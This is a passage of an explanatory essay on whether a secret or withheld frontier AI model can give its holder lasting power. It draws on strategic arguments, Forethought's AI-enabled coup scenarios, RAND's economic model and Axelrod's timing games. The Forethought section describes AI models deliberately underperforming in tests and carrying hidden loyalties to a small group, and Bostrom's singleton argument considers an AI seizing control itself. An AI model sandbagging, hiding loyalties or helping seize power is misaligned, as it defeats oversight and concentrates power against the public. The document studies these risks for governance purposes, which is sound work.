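# Temporary advantages from secret or withheld AI models: influence, exposure and social adaptation

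## The question and the terms it needs

A company, government or small group may, for a few months at a time, control an AI model much stronger than anyone else's. It may keep the model from outsiders, or even keep the model's existence secret. A question in AI governance is whether such a short advantage can have long effects. Part of the question is whether the people in control could use the model to gain influence that would outlast their lead, before anyone noticed and reacted. The other part is the effect on everyone else, who may have to adjust all at once to a large rise in what AI can do.

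Suppose an AI laboratory finishes training a model in March. The model writes software, does research and argues a case better than any rival system, and the nearest rival will need until September to match it. Two thousand employees use it every day. Outside the company, a handful of officials have seen some test scores and a few journalists have heard rumours, but hardly anyone knows what the model can do. The managers want to weaken a licensing bill and win a large government contract. How much more of this can they achieve by September with the model than without it, and how much of that gain will they still have a year later?

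### Who is ahead, and who knows it

The laboratory in this example is the *holder*, meaning the company, state or group that controls the stronger model. Its *lead* is the time a rival would need to match the holder's strongest model, here six months. A lead does not measure how much better the model is, because six months may be worth far more when progress is fast than when it is slow.

The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all spend months inside their companies before release, according to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers. It reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the company held back for months longer a model that had reached gold-medal level at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. Companies use part of the delay for safety testing. They also have a commercial reason to wait, since selling access to a good automated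 researcher gives competitors the same help.

*Internal deployment* means the use of a model only inside the organisation that developed it. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early report on how to govern the practice, describes how it can differ from a public release. The model may run with weaker safeguards and wider permissions, such as the right to change the company's own code. The company may also use it for AI research, so that each model helps to build the next. Access may be open to all staff or limited to one team or a few executives. If only five executives can give the strongest model certain kinds of task, those five are the holder for those tasks, and the rest of the company are outsiders too.

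A company's lead is the distance between its best model and its rivals' best models, including unreleased ones. This is easy to confuse with the distance between the company's own internal and public models. A company may have a far better model in-house than any it sells and still have no lead, because a rival has an equally good one in-house. Outsiders can compare the public models, but they would have to compare the hidden ones to know the lead.

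Outsiders also know more about some models than about others. A *withheld model* is one that outsiders know exists but cannot use, or that only a selected few of them can use. For example, Anthropic's staff used its "Model 2" heavily, and the company described it in a risk report but had no plans to release it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An *undisclosed model* is one whose existence or abilities are unknown outside the organisation that made it, so outsiders cannot give a current example.

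Many arrangements lie between full secrecy and full disclosure. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, examined internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. In November, by contrast, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) to publish internal figures on how well the company's models predict text, although he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz used the chart of these figures to identify a further gap between the public GPT-6.2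 and the next internal model. So outsiders may know that a stronger model exists, and roughly how much stronger it is on one measure, without knowing what it could do in a negotiation or an election campaign.

*Exposure* means outsiders learning that the advantage exists, whether from its use, a leak or a report. It can be deliberate. For example, an Anthropic mathematician announced an unreleased version of Claude by presenting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis obtained with it.

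### Means of influence, and whom it reaches

*Persuasion* is changing beliefs or actions through reasons and information the person can inspect. *Deception* is changing them through falsehood, a false identity or a concealed purpose. The laboratory in the example is using persuasion, however good its model is, if it has the model write an accurate, well-sourced brief against the licensing bill and sends it to legislators under the laboratory's own name. If it sends the same brief as letters from five hundred invented constituents, it deceives, even if every sentence in the letters is true. It also deceives if its public chatbot inserts arguments against the bill into conversations where people asked for help with something else.

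Some cases are hard to classify. A brief may contain only true statements but run to nine hundred pages, so that a legislator could inspect the reasons in principle but never will. Or the laboratory may sign its brief without disclosing that a model far more capable than any its readers have used chose each argument to suit them. It is debatable whether that silence conceals a purpose. The distinction is still worth keeping because exposure damages the two kinds of influence differently. A company that argued openly can go on arguing after exposure, and the people it convinced may well stay convinced, whereas one that invented its supporters will probably lose much of what it gained and may face penalties.

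*Mass influence* works on many people, usually by a little each, while *influence over a few people* works on officials, executives or others who can decide a matter by themselves. In a two-candidate election with a million voters, a candidate who trails by two percentage points is 20,000 votes behind, so just over 10,000 voters must switch to change the result. If a conversation with a chatbot switches one voter in a hundred, the campaign must reach about a million people, which is the whole electorate. If a five-member commission stands three to two against the laboratory, changing one member's mind is enough to reverse the decision.

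A million conversations also leave a million records, and recipients can compare what they were told, while a few private briefings leave little trace. But a senior official has advisers and lawyers, expects lobbying and has heard most of the arguments before, so the one commissioner may be much harder to persuade than the average voter. Nobody has good measurements of how much harder. AI systems now out-persuade human experts in experiments, but these recruit members of the public, and researchers cannot randomly assign several hundred heads of regulatory agencies to treatment and control groups. Most of the evidence therefore concerns mass influence, although influencing a few people may well be more promising for a holder with only months to use its advantage.

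Neither route requires argument. The holder gains influence when a ministry comes to depend on its analysis, or when an investor profits from that analysis.

### What has to hold for a short lead to matter

*Lasting influence* is power over beliefs, decisions or institutions that remains after rivals have caught up. For a temporary lead to produce it, four things must all be true:

1. The gap in ability is large enough to make a practical difference.
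2. The gap yields influence, over the public or over people who decide.
3. Use of the model does not provoke an effective response in time.
4. The influence outlives the gap.

A chain of this kind is less likely to hold than its links suggest when considered separately. If each of the four links had a 60 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 13 percent chance. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has defensible estimates for all four links. A 13 percent chance of a permanent shift in power would still be serious, so the chain can be unlikely to hold and still be a reason for concern.

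Even the holder may struggle to establish that the gap is large. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. The word "controls" also implies that the model does what the holder wants, which is necessary for the holder to use it for its own purposes. But people inside the leading companies describe their strongest internal models as difficult to contain in tests.

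The requirement about response is partly about timing. Let *T* be the time the holder needs to gain the influence it wants, *L* the lead, *E* the time from first use to exposure, and *R* the time others need, once they know, to respond effectively. The holder succeeds only if *T* is shorter than both *L* and *E* + *R*. With a lead of six months, a plan that takes four months fails if exposure comes after one month and the response takes two. If the response is a new law that takes a year, exposure after one month does not stop the plan. Exposure can also happen without a response. In one public case, outsiders learned of Model 2 in August, and no outside rule obliged Anthropic to stop using it.

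The links also have opposing effects. Using the model more boldly yields more influence but is easier to notice. A larger gap makes quiet methods more effective, and the model may give good advice on staying unnoticed, but a larger gap also gives rivals and governments more reason to look. Much of the disagreement over temporary leads is about which of these effects is stronger.

The most extreme case is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chose to. Apollo Research describes a scenario close to this, in which a company's AI research speeds itself up until the company can gather economic and political power undetected and a small group could attempt a coup. The scenario is inferred from incentives and mechanisms, and no one has observed it. A much smaller advantage can still have lasting influence. For example, if an advantage in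 persuasion helps pass a law by one vote or win a ten-year contract, the law or contract can remain in force after the advantage has gone.

### When the step itself is the problem

Even if the holder is scrupulous and uses its model only to write code, society may still face difficulty when the model is released. A *capability jump* is a large, sudden rise in what the best model available to the public can do. Two laboratories may make the same progress in a year, but if one releases four models and the other releases only its last, the public sees the first laboratory's progress in four steps and the second's in one.

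One measure of the size of such a step is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a ten-hour horizon has even odds of succeeding at work that would take a skilled person ten hours. The model is usually much faster than that, and METR (2026) has warned against taking the figure to mean that it can work alone for ten hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if the leading laboratory released nothing for a year, its next release would bring a roughly tenfold rise. Tenfold rises can differ in difficulty, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that the rise from 3 to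 30 minutes was much easier for AI than the rise from 30 minutes to five hours.

A jump can come without a new product name. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated attacks against small, undefended company networks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that in 3 of 10 attempts, a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a network that no model had completed before.

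Withholding a model can make the jump at release larger, but it can also soften the effects. AI Frontiers calls the months before release a possible "adaptation buffer", in which security firms, for instance, could use the internal model to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar one. This works only if the right outsiders know about the model and can use it, because keeping it secret makes the jump larger without helping anyone prepare.

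### Where things stood in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, including one over whether to keep future models for internal use only. Rivals follow within months. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, and by six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have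 trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to some 40 organisations in April, it expected rivals to need 6 to 18 months to catch up, Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level in British government tests of cyberattack skill within weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. All these comparisons use models that outsiders could test, and there is no public measurement of the lead between the strongest internal models.

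### The kinds of evidence

Several bodies of work each cover part of the chain. Strategic arguments describe how a short lead could become lasting power. They can establish that a route is possible, but not how likely anyone is to complete it. Game theory gives a precise account of the choice between using a hidden advantage and saving it, but only by assuming what each side knows and wants. History provides real cases of secret technical advantages and their outcomes, though none of those advantages was a machine that could itself argue, plan and do research.

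Measurements of how fast rivals catch up show the size and length of the gap, but not whether anyone can turn it into influence. The record of models withheld in 2026 shows how outsiders learned about them, but it can't include models that outsiders never learned about. Persuasion experiments can establish cause and effect, but mostly for brief contact with members of the public and for models that researchers could access. Studies of real influence campaigns show what happens outside the laboratory, but they include only campaigns that someone detected, so they would miss a holder who succeeded in secret. Research on how people and institutions adapt draws largely on technologies that spread over years, while a release after long withholding could compress the same adjustment into weeks.

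## Arguments that a short lead can become lasting power

Most strategic arguments about AI leads trace back to philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which popularized the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom argued that a project might gain one by developing superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking, only months before anyone else.

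The argument that a short lead can become lasting power has three premises. The first is that an AI that is good at AI research can improve itself, turning a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in ability. The second is that a project with such a gap can stop its rivals before they catch up. The third is that whoever controls the project, or the AI itself, chooses to do so. If all three hold, one project could end the race and become a *singleton*, a single authority that nobody else can challenge.

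People have often declined to gamble for dominance, just as few would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom contends that many of the factors that hold people back do not apply to artificial systems. But when a company or government uses an obedient model, people still make the choice, and their caution can still restrain them. The premise that the holder of a lead would be willing to gamble is therefore weaker for human holders than for an AI acting on its own.

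Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's chapter (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014) raised two further difficulties. Grace noted that even if the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, a small group inside the project would have found it hard to do so. The other difficulty was scale, since on one estimate a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give it only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought governments would probably seize the assets of a firm that came to dominate the economy. He made an exception for a fast jump in capability that took most of the world by surprise, and an undisclosed model could produce such a surprise.

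### Leads when everyone is advancing

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that a decisive advantage does not require a sudden jump. He supposed that AI would change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, with many companies and countries taking part, but 10 to 100 times faster. His argument then went roughly as follows:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a great power with technology thirty years ahead of everyone else's could have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860.
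2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months is worth as much as thirty years used to be.
3. An AI company can keep a lead of that length. Investors already tolerate years of losses, and leaks and spying will not speed up as much as research does.
4. So one project could well gain a decisive strategic advantage even if progress is gradual. Kokotajlo put the chance at 30 percent or more.

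Critics of the first premise cited Afghanistan, where American forces had a technological advantage of about this size but still suffered a political defeat. Others pointed out that a company thirty years ahead in one technology would lack the broader advantages of a country thirty years ahead in everything, and would need time to turn its software into ships or aircraft.

In his reply, Christiano disputed the third premise. He argued that a company that hoards its discoveries gives up the income from selling them, which it needs to buy chips, energy and other firms' technology. If AI is making the economy grow very fast, a company that relies on past investment soon becomes poor relative to competitors that sell their products and reinvest. Kokotajlo answered that a company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, and that a government could fund a secret project from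 taxes. Christiano accepted that a major power might get far enough ahead to win a war, but he doubted that a company could.

Kokotajlo later realized that he had also confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 100 discoveries that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival makes 100 a year. The lead is one year. If everyone starts making discoveries ten times faster, the rival needs about five weeks to make the same 100. But the lead that Kokotajlo thought necessary also shrinks tenfold, from thirty years to three, so the company still has a thirtieth of that requirement.

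Faster progress helps the leader only if the leader makes a large share of new discoveries and keeps them private. If 90 percent of its progress comes from research that everyone can use, its lead in time will shrink quickly as research speeds up. Kokotajlo still thought that doing around 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a period of faster progress would probably be enough for a company. He imagined the company taking control of the US government without a war, through lobbying and activism, using better technology than other lobbyists have and perhaps some underhand methods.

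### Taking control from the inside

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes in detail how a small group might use AI to seize power. It starts from the premise that even dictators need other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak documents, and workers can strike. AI that can do these people's jobs would make their cooperation unnecessary. The argument concerns systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

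One danger is an AI workforce that obeys a single leader. A president might demand, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow presidential orders. If their designers also tell the robots to obey the law but don't specify which instruction takes priority, the robots may carry out an illegal order. During a war scare, the military could rush them into service before anyone resolves the problem. The president would not have to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. The president would not need a lead in AI either, because the robots could run on a model that many companies can make.

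A short lead could also become lasting power through a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company could have its automated researchers make the next model secretly loyal to him or her. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and copies of them would eventually work in ministries and the armed forces. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that conceal their aims. Forethought thought in 2025 that it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed, because too many people would have to be involved, but automation would remove the need for those people. A lead matters because auditors with weaker AI may be unable to find what a stronger AI has hidden. The time available is limited, because the auditors' tools improve as rivals catch up.

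The danger most relevant to temporary leads is exclusive access, in which a few people can use capabilities that nobody else has. If all sides had equally good AI, they could keep one another in check, but Forethought gives reasons to expect access to narrow. Training costs are rising beyond what most organisations can pay, the first company to automate AI research may move far ahead of the others, and a government may merge several projects into one for security. Inside the leading project, managers may restrict their own staff's access to dangerous capabilities while demanding unrestricted use for themselves. Once AI does the research, fewer employees need access to the model.

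These few people could also hide how capable their models are. Forethought pointed out in 2025 that no rule required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used internally. A model loyal to its managers could also deliberately do badly in tests. The group would then have, in effect, an enormous secret staff of experts. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy needs no more computation than a human brain.

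To turn a short lead into control of a state, a group has to do several quite different things, which depend to varying degrees on persuasion, deception and strategy advice.

| Use of exclusive access | What the model provides | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying for rules that hold back competitors | Arguments and draft legislation | Persuasion, or deception if the lobbyists hide their purpose |
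| Hiding the model's abilities from testers | Deliberately poor test results | Deception |
| Winning elections by large majorities | Messages fitted to particular voters, and disinformation | Persuasion and deception |
| Weakening courts and legislatures | Advice on alliances, legal loopholes and deniable moves | Strategy advice, which the leader then acts on |
| Making officers believe that a coup has already succeeded | Hacked messages, or false advice from an AI system the officers trust | Deception |
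| Building weapons in secret or taking over military robots | Weapons research and hacking | Little, since the group can use force without winning anyone over |

The last route depends least on what voters and officials think, but it requires the most advanced technology. The group would need factories that run without human workers, or an army that already relies on robots the group can hack. The other routes work through people, and Forethought offers scenarios for them. In one, a head of state with sole access to a superhuman AI workforce wins landslide elections with perfectly targeted messages, prosecutes opponents selectively, and attacks the country's own infrastructure while blaming a foreign power. The head of state uses the attack to justify emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. The scenario depends on better messages producing landslides, but it isn't evidence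 that AI can move that many votes, which experiments would have to test.

Strategy advice may be a more plausible way to use a short lead than trying to win over millions of people. A head of state who already has wide legal powers needs the model only to find a neglected statute, or to identify the two judges whose replacement would change a court. But the leader's opponents also have lawyers, and even an unusually clever plan can fail if a minister refuses to sign an order. It is also uncertain how much better the model's plan would be than one produced by a capable human staff.

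Forethought's argument applies to short leads because the lead has to last only until the group has taken control. Suppose a president uses a six-month advantage to pack the electoral commission. When rival models arrive in the seventh month, the opposition can get excellent advice from them, but the commission will still be packed. A leader who then replaces officials and soldiers with loyal AI would be even harder to remove. Forethought thinks that technical safeguards, outside oversight and wider sharing of advanced capabilities could make the risk very low, partly because many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up.

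Apollo Research's scenario of a company gathering power undetected begins earlier, when outsiders might still notice what the company is doing. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so automating their work is among the most valuable ways a company can use its own model. The company furthest ahead gains the most from this, and it may never release some of its systems. The public and the government would then no longer see new abilities arrive in products. In this scenario, the disruption of democratic institutions could be gradual or abrupt.

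Christiano's point about money also applies here, because a company that stops selling its best models has to pay for data centres some other way. Very large orders for chips and electricity are hard to hide, so outsiders might see that the company was growing without knowing what its models could do. Apollo Research proposes that companies give selected government agencies information about internal systems before using them. This would let some outsiders respond without informing competitors, but it would not help if the recipients were part of the group seeking power.

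### Leads that grow through the economy

A leader might also gain lasting power without any conspiracy, because its economy grows faster than everyone else's. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Tobias Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models this possibility with two economies, a leader and a follower. It tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their AI technology, how widely they use it (deployment), and how much hardware they have to run it on. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much as the follower.

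The gaps reinforce one another. Better technology makes it worthwhile to use AI more widely, and wider use provides experience that improves the technology. The additional income pays for more hardware, which allows still wider use. Imitation narrows the gaps, as does the slowdown that comes when the leader already uses AI in most of the places where it is useful. Sytsma calls it a *decisive economic advantage* when the forces that widen the gaps are stronger than those that close them, so that the follower cannot restore the balance in time.

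One of Sytsma's cases, the "development flywheel", shows how this works. While hardware is plentiful, only two equations are needed:

- yearly change in the technology gap = 0.9 × deployment gap − 0.2 × technology gap
- yearly change in the deployment gap = 0.9 × technology gap − 0.2 × deployment gap

On its own, each gap would close at a rate of 20 percent a year, but each also widens the other. Suppose the leader starts about 10 percent ahead in both, which makes each gap 0.1. Both gaps then grow at a rate of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 times their size per year, so they double about once a year. After three years each gap is about 0.8, which puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2.3 in both technology and deployment. If investment adjusts quickly, the two factors multiply, and the leader's income per person is about five times the follower's.

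If both gaps would close when left alone, they widen together only when the product of the two feedbacks is larger than the product of the two closing rates. The flywheel case meets this condition, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is larger than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In the "scaling wall" case, the feedbacks are only 0.05 and 0.1, and both gaps close at 25 percent a year. The lead fades because 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 is smaller than 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The gaps also widen if better AI speeds up AI research so much that the technology gap grows by itself, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion.

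A hardware shortage slows all this but does not necessarily stop it, because the leader can still run some AI, just not as much as it would like. If the leader in the flywheel case invests enough of its extra income in hardware, the gap still widens, although with Sytsma's values it takes about four and a half years to double instead of one. The shortage then protects the leader, since the poorer follower cannot afford to build hardware as fast.

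Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions, and in about half of them the leader had a hundred times the follower's income within twenty years. That share depends on the ranges Sytsma chose for the assumptions, so it should not be read as a 50 percent probability. Sytsma sampled evenly between −0.3 and 0.5 for the number that determines whether the technology gap is self-reinforcing, so roughly five-eighths of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Those runs made up 96 percent of the ones that reached a hundredfold gap. No historical data exist for the two feedbacks between technology and deployment, so Sytsma let each take any value from 0 to 1.

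When the leader's initial advantage lasted three months and investment adjusted quickly, 46 percent of runs reached the hundredfold gap. An advantage lasting two years raised this to 62 percent. In the model, an eight times longer head start makes a moderate difference, but whether a lead grows or disappears depends largely on the strength of the feedbacks.

Dominance would still take years to reach. A shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The follower therefore has time to react, but its chances depend on what caused the gap. Sytsma tested strong measures to slow the leader's research and hardware expansion, beginning when the leader was already five times richer. These measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only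 12 percent of runs with one.

The model fits a widely used product better than a secret one. A company that keeps its best AI in-house gets little of the experience that comes from millions of users and gives up much of the income that would pay for hardware. It can fully use only one of the loops in the model, the one in which AI improves AI. The model also measures income, so it doesn't show whether a richer country or bloc would gain political control over a poorer one.

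### What rivals, governments and organisations do meanwhile

Imitation most weakens the arguments that need a lead to last for years. If rivals can match a model within months, as they did in several cases in 2026, a company has little time to build the kind of dominance that Sytsma describes. Imitation matters much less to a group whose plan depends on a single election or emergency decree. Copying a model may also be easier than matching the data centres needed to use it widely. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to leading American ones, which narrowed the gap in technology but did not give China equally large data centres.

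Rivals could also combine against a leader, or a government could take over the leading company. Kokotajlo doubted that a large coalition would work, because it would have to share research among many members, any of whom might leak it to the leader. A single company could protect its secrets more easily. He expected two or three coalitions of similar strength. Christiano thought firms that traded with one another would already have most of the benefits of a coalition. Sytsma's simulations leave out alliances, so they probably overstate how easily a leader could pull away.

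The objection that a coalition or a government would step in is weakest for an undisclosed model, because they can act only against an advantage they know about. Seizure by the state would stop a company from dominating the government, but the officials who took over the model would then control it themselves. In several of Forethought's scenarios, the danger begins when a government puts all advanced AI development under one authority.

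Eric Drexler, a technology researcher, questions whether a state with a lead in AI would dare to act on it. His *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that no state can be justifiably confident of winning. States do not know what the next generation of AI will make possible, how their weapons would perform against an enemy that adapts, or what their rivals have built or stolen. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. Certainty could be even more dangerous, because a state that believed it was about to lose for good might attack first. It might set off a nuclear explosion high above the coast, which would destroy the electronics in data centres hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing people.

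Drexler's argument gives states a strong reason not to bid openly for dominance, but it has less force against smaller uses of an advantage. If the laboratory with the licensing bill uses its model to lobby and fails, it loses a vote and perhaps some of its reputation, but an attack on its data centres is unlikely. Uncertainty about how long a lead will last may even encourage quiet influence, because it gives the holder a reason to use the lead while it can.

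In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the speed at which people and organisations change limits how fast AI can affect the world. This is a reason to doubt that any such advantage would take effect quickly. They also doubt that AI will become superintelligent. A holder's advantage may differ from task to task. Political strategy has few answers that anyone can check, so a model that is far ahead of its rivals in mathematics may have a much smaller advantage as a political adviser.

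If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations change slowly, many plans for using a withheld model would take longer than the lead lasts. A ministry may need a year to change its procurement rules, however good the analysis it receives. But regulators and courts are slow too, which protects the model's holder, and some decisions require little organisational change. One commissioner, for example, can change a vote in an afternoon. Organisational slowness is therefore a better argument against rapid economic dominance than against influence over a few officials.

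### Premises that need evidence

Part of the disagreement is factual, and measurements of how quickly rivals catch up can test it. Kokotajlo's argument depends on what share of a leading company's progress comes from its own work and stays secret. If rivals repeatedly reach the same level within a few months despite secrecy, that share is probably too small to support the argument, at least with present methods.

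Forethought's political routes depend on how much more influence a holder gets from the strongest model than from one everybody can use. Persuasion experiments can measure this difference for ordinary voters and show whether their opinions change back after a few weeks, but they cannot show whether the model would find a better legal strategy. Studies of real influence campaigns can help show whether people notice the influence.

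Historical cases and the models withheld in 2026 offer evidence on whether a group can use an advantage without being exposed. Past technologies can show how long organisations take to change their habits, and so how much a holder could achieve during a lead of a given length. Estimating Sytsma's feedbacks would require different data on how much wide use of AI improves the next model and how much use grows when models improve. Without those data, Sytsma's model is compatible with both a lead that disappears and one that grows for decades.

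Some premises will remain uncertain even with much better data. Until an AI surpasses human experts in every relevant field, nobody can test how a government would respond to one. A holder's willingness to use an advantage may also depend on one or two people. Drexler's point about uncertainty applies to the holder too, which doesn't know how large its advantage is or when others will discover it but still has to decide whether to act.

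## Game theory on when to use a hidden advantage

An army that has broken its enemy's code faces much the same decision as the holder of a secret AI model. If it acts on what it reads, it may win a battle, but the enemy may guess what happened and change the code. If it waits for a more important battle, the enemy may change the code anyway. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, treats broken codes, double agents, spies and new weapons as the same problem, because each makes surprise possible but may be revealed when it is used.

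Axelrod illustrated the problem with a dice game. Each roll sets the stakes, and the player either acts on that roll or pays to stay in the game and wait for a higher one. With Axelrod's figures, a player who acts on every roll gains $7 on average. Waiting for a three or more raises this to $8.25, the best possible result. Waiting for a six loses $3, because sixes are rare and waiting costs money. The best policy is therefore to let smaller occasions pass and act whenever the stakes reach a certain threshold.

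### The threshold rule

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, applied this idea to secret ways into other people's computers. An attacker who knows of a flaw that the software's maker has not found can break in, but the break-in may lead the target to find the flaw and repair it. Two probabilities describe the attacker's position:

- *Stealth*, *S*, is the chance that the advantage will still work in the next period if its owner uses it now.
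- *Persistence*, *P*, is the chance that it will still work in the next period if its owner saves it.

Let *s* be the current stakes, meaning the immediate gain from using the advantage. Let *V* be the value of entering a period with the advantage intact and using it well from then on. The discount factor *w* converts later gains into present ones, so *w* = 0.9 means that a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now. The owner then compares two amounts:

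- value of using the advantage now = *s* + *wSV*
- value of saving it = *wPV*

Using a hidden advantage is better when *s* is larger than *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*. Here *P* − *S* is the extra risk of losing the advantage from using it, and *wV* is what the owner would lose if that happened.

The threshold depends on *V*, but *V* also depends on how well the owner chooses the threshold, so they have to be worked out together. Suppose the stakes in each period are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, later gains count in full (*w* = 1), and *S* = 0.3. Call the threshold *c*. By saving the advantage, the holder can always secure *PV*. Using it adds *s* − *c* whenever the stakes are above the threshold, and this surplus averages (1 − *c*)²/2 per period. So

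*V* = *PV* + (1 − *c*)²/2.

With *P* = 0.8, this becomes *V* = 2.5(1 − *c*)² and the rule gives *c* = 0.5*V*, so the threshold *c* is about 0.42. With *P* = 0.5, the equations become *V* = (1 − *c*)² and *c* = 0.2*V*, and the threshold drops to about 0.15.

| | *P* = 0.8 | *P* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average life of an unused advantage | 5 periods | 2 periods |
| Threshold for use | 0.42 | 0.15 |
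| Chance that a period's stakes are high enough | 58% | 85% |
| Average stakes when the holder acts | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Value of the advantage with the best threshold | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Value if the holder acts every time | 0.71 | 0.71 |

If a period is a month, these leads last five months and two months on average. The holder of the shorter lead acts sooner and for smaller gains. It also benefits little from careful timing, since acting at every opportunity would earn it almost as much.

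The calculation assumes that the lead is equally likely to end in any month, but a holder may have a good idea of when its rivals will catch up. Suppose the holder knows that its lead will last exactly six months, and that the advantage is safe until then if it does nothing. With stealth still at 0.3, the threshold starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.65, 0.59, 0.50 and 0.35 in the following months. In the last month it is zero, because the advantage can no longer be saved for later. The holder would be choosy at first and take almost any opportunity towards the end.

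High stealth makes an advantage more valuable but lowers the threshold of stakes for using it, because the owner can probably use it again. The threshold is higher when enormous stakes are possible but rare. Axelrod also noted an argument for using an advantage in peacetime. If it is as likely to disappear in a quiet year as in a year of war, few important events will occur before it is gone, so the owner may as well use it for something smaller, such as influencing a rival's choice of weapons.

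The persistence of the software flaws that Axelrod and Iliev considered may be falling. They cited research in which other people rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the flaws found in two web browsers over three years. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), AI agents can now find the same flaw independently and cheaply. By the threshold rule, this should lead attackers to use the flaws they know about sooner and on less important targets.

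Axelrod and Iliev applied the rule to four cases, including Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The worm relied on four previously unknown flaws, so it probably had low persistence, but it escaped detection for 17 months. Low persistence, good stealth and high stakes all favour early use, and Stuxnet was apparently used early. But Axelrod and Iliev judged these quantities after the event, so the case illustrates the rule without really testing it. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, analysed the same four cases with a different formula and could explain them too.

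Paulson and Griffin objected that the original formula leaves out losses after exposure, such as the diplomatic damage when Germany discovered that someone had bugged Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. They also doubted that anyone could measure the stakes, since every situation seems high-stakes in a polarised government. To include such losses in the worked example, suppose the holder loses 0.5, half the largest possible gain, whenever its own action ends the advantage. The threshold then rises from 0.42 to 0.53 for the longer lead, and from 0.15 to 0.22 for the shorter one. The penalty makes both holders more cautious, but the one with the shorter lead is still much more willing to act.

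### When acting gives away the secret

In these calculations, chance decides whether the opponent discovers the advantage. A more attentive opponent would draw conclusions from what the holder does. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler introduced games with such opponents in the 1960s. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) surveys what they and others proved.

Two players play the same game many times, and whatever one wins, the other loses. A coin toss at the start decides whether they play version A or version B throughout, and only one player learns the result. In each round, the informed player picks top or bottom while the opponent picks left or right. Both then see the choices, but the opponent does not see the payoffs. The informed player wins 1 at top-left in version A and at bottom-right in version B. Every other outcome gives both players 0.

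The obvious way for the informed player to use the information is to pick top in A and bottom in B. This earns 1/2 on average in the first round, when the opponent can only guess the version. But it also reveals the version, so from then on the opponent picks right in A and left in B, and the informed player wins nothing.

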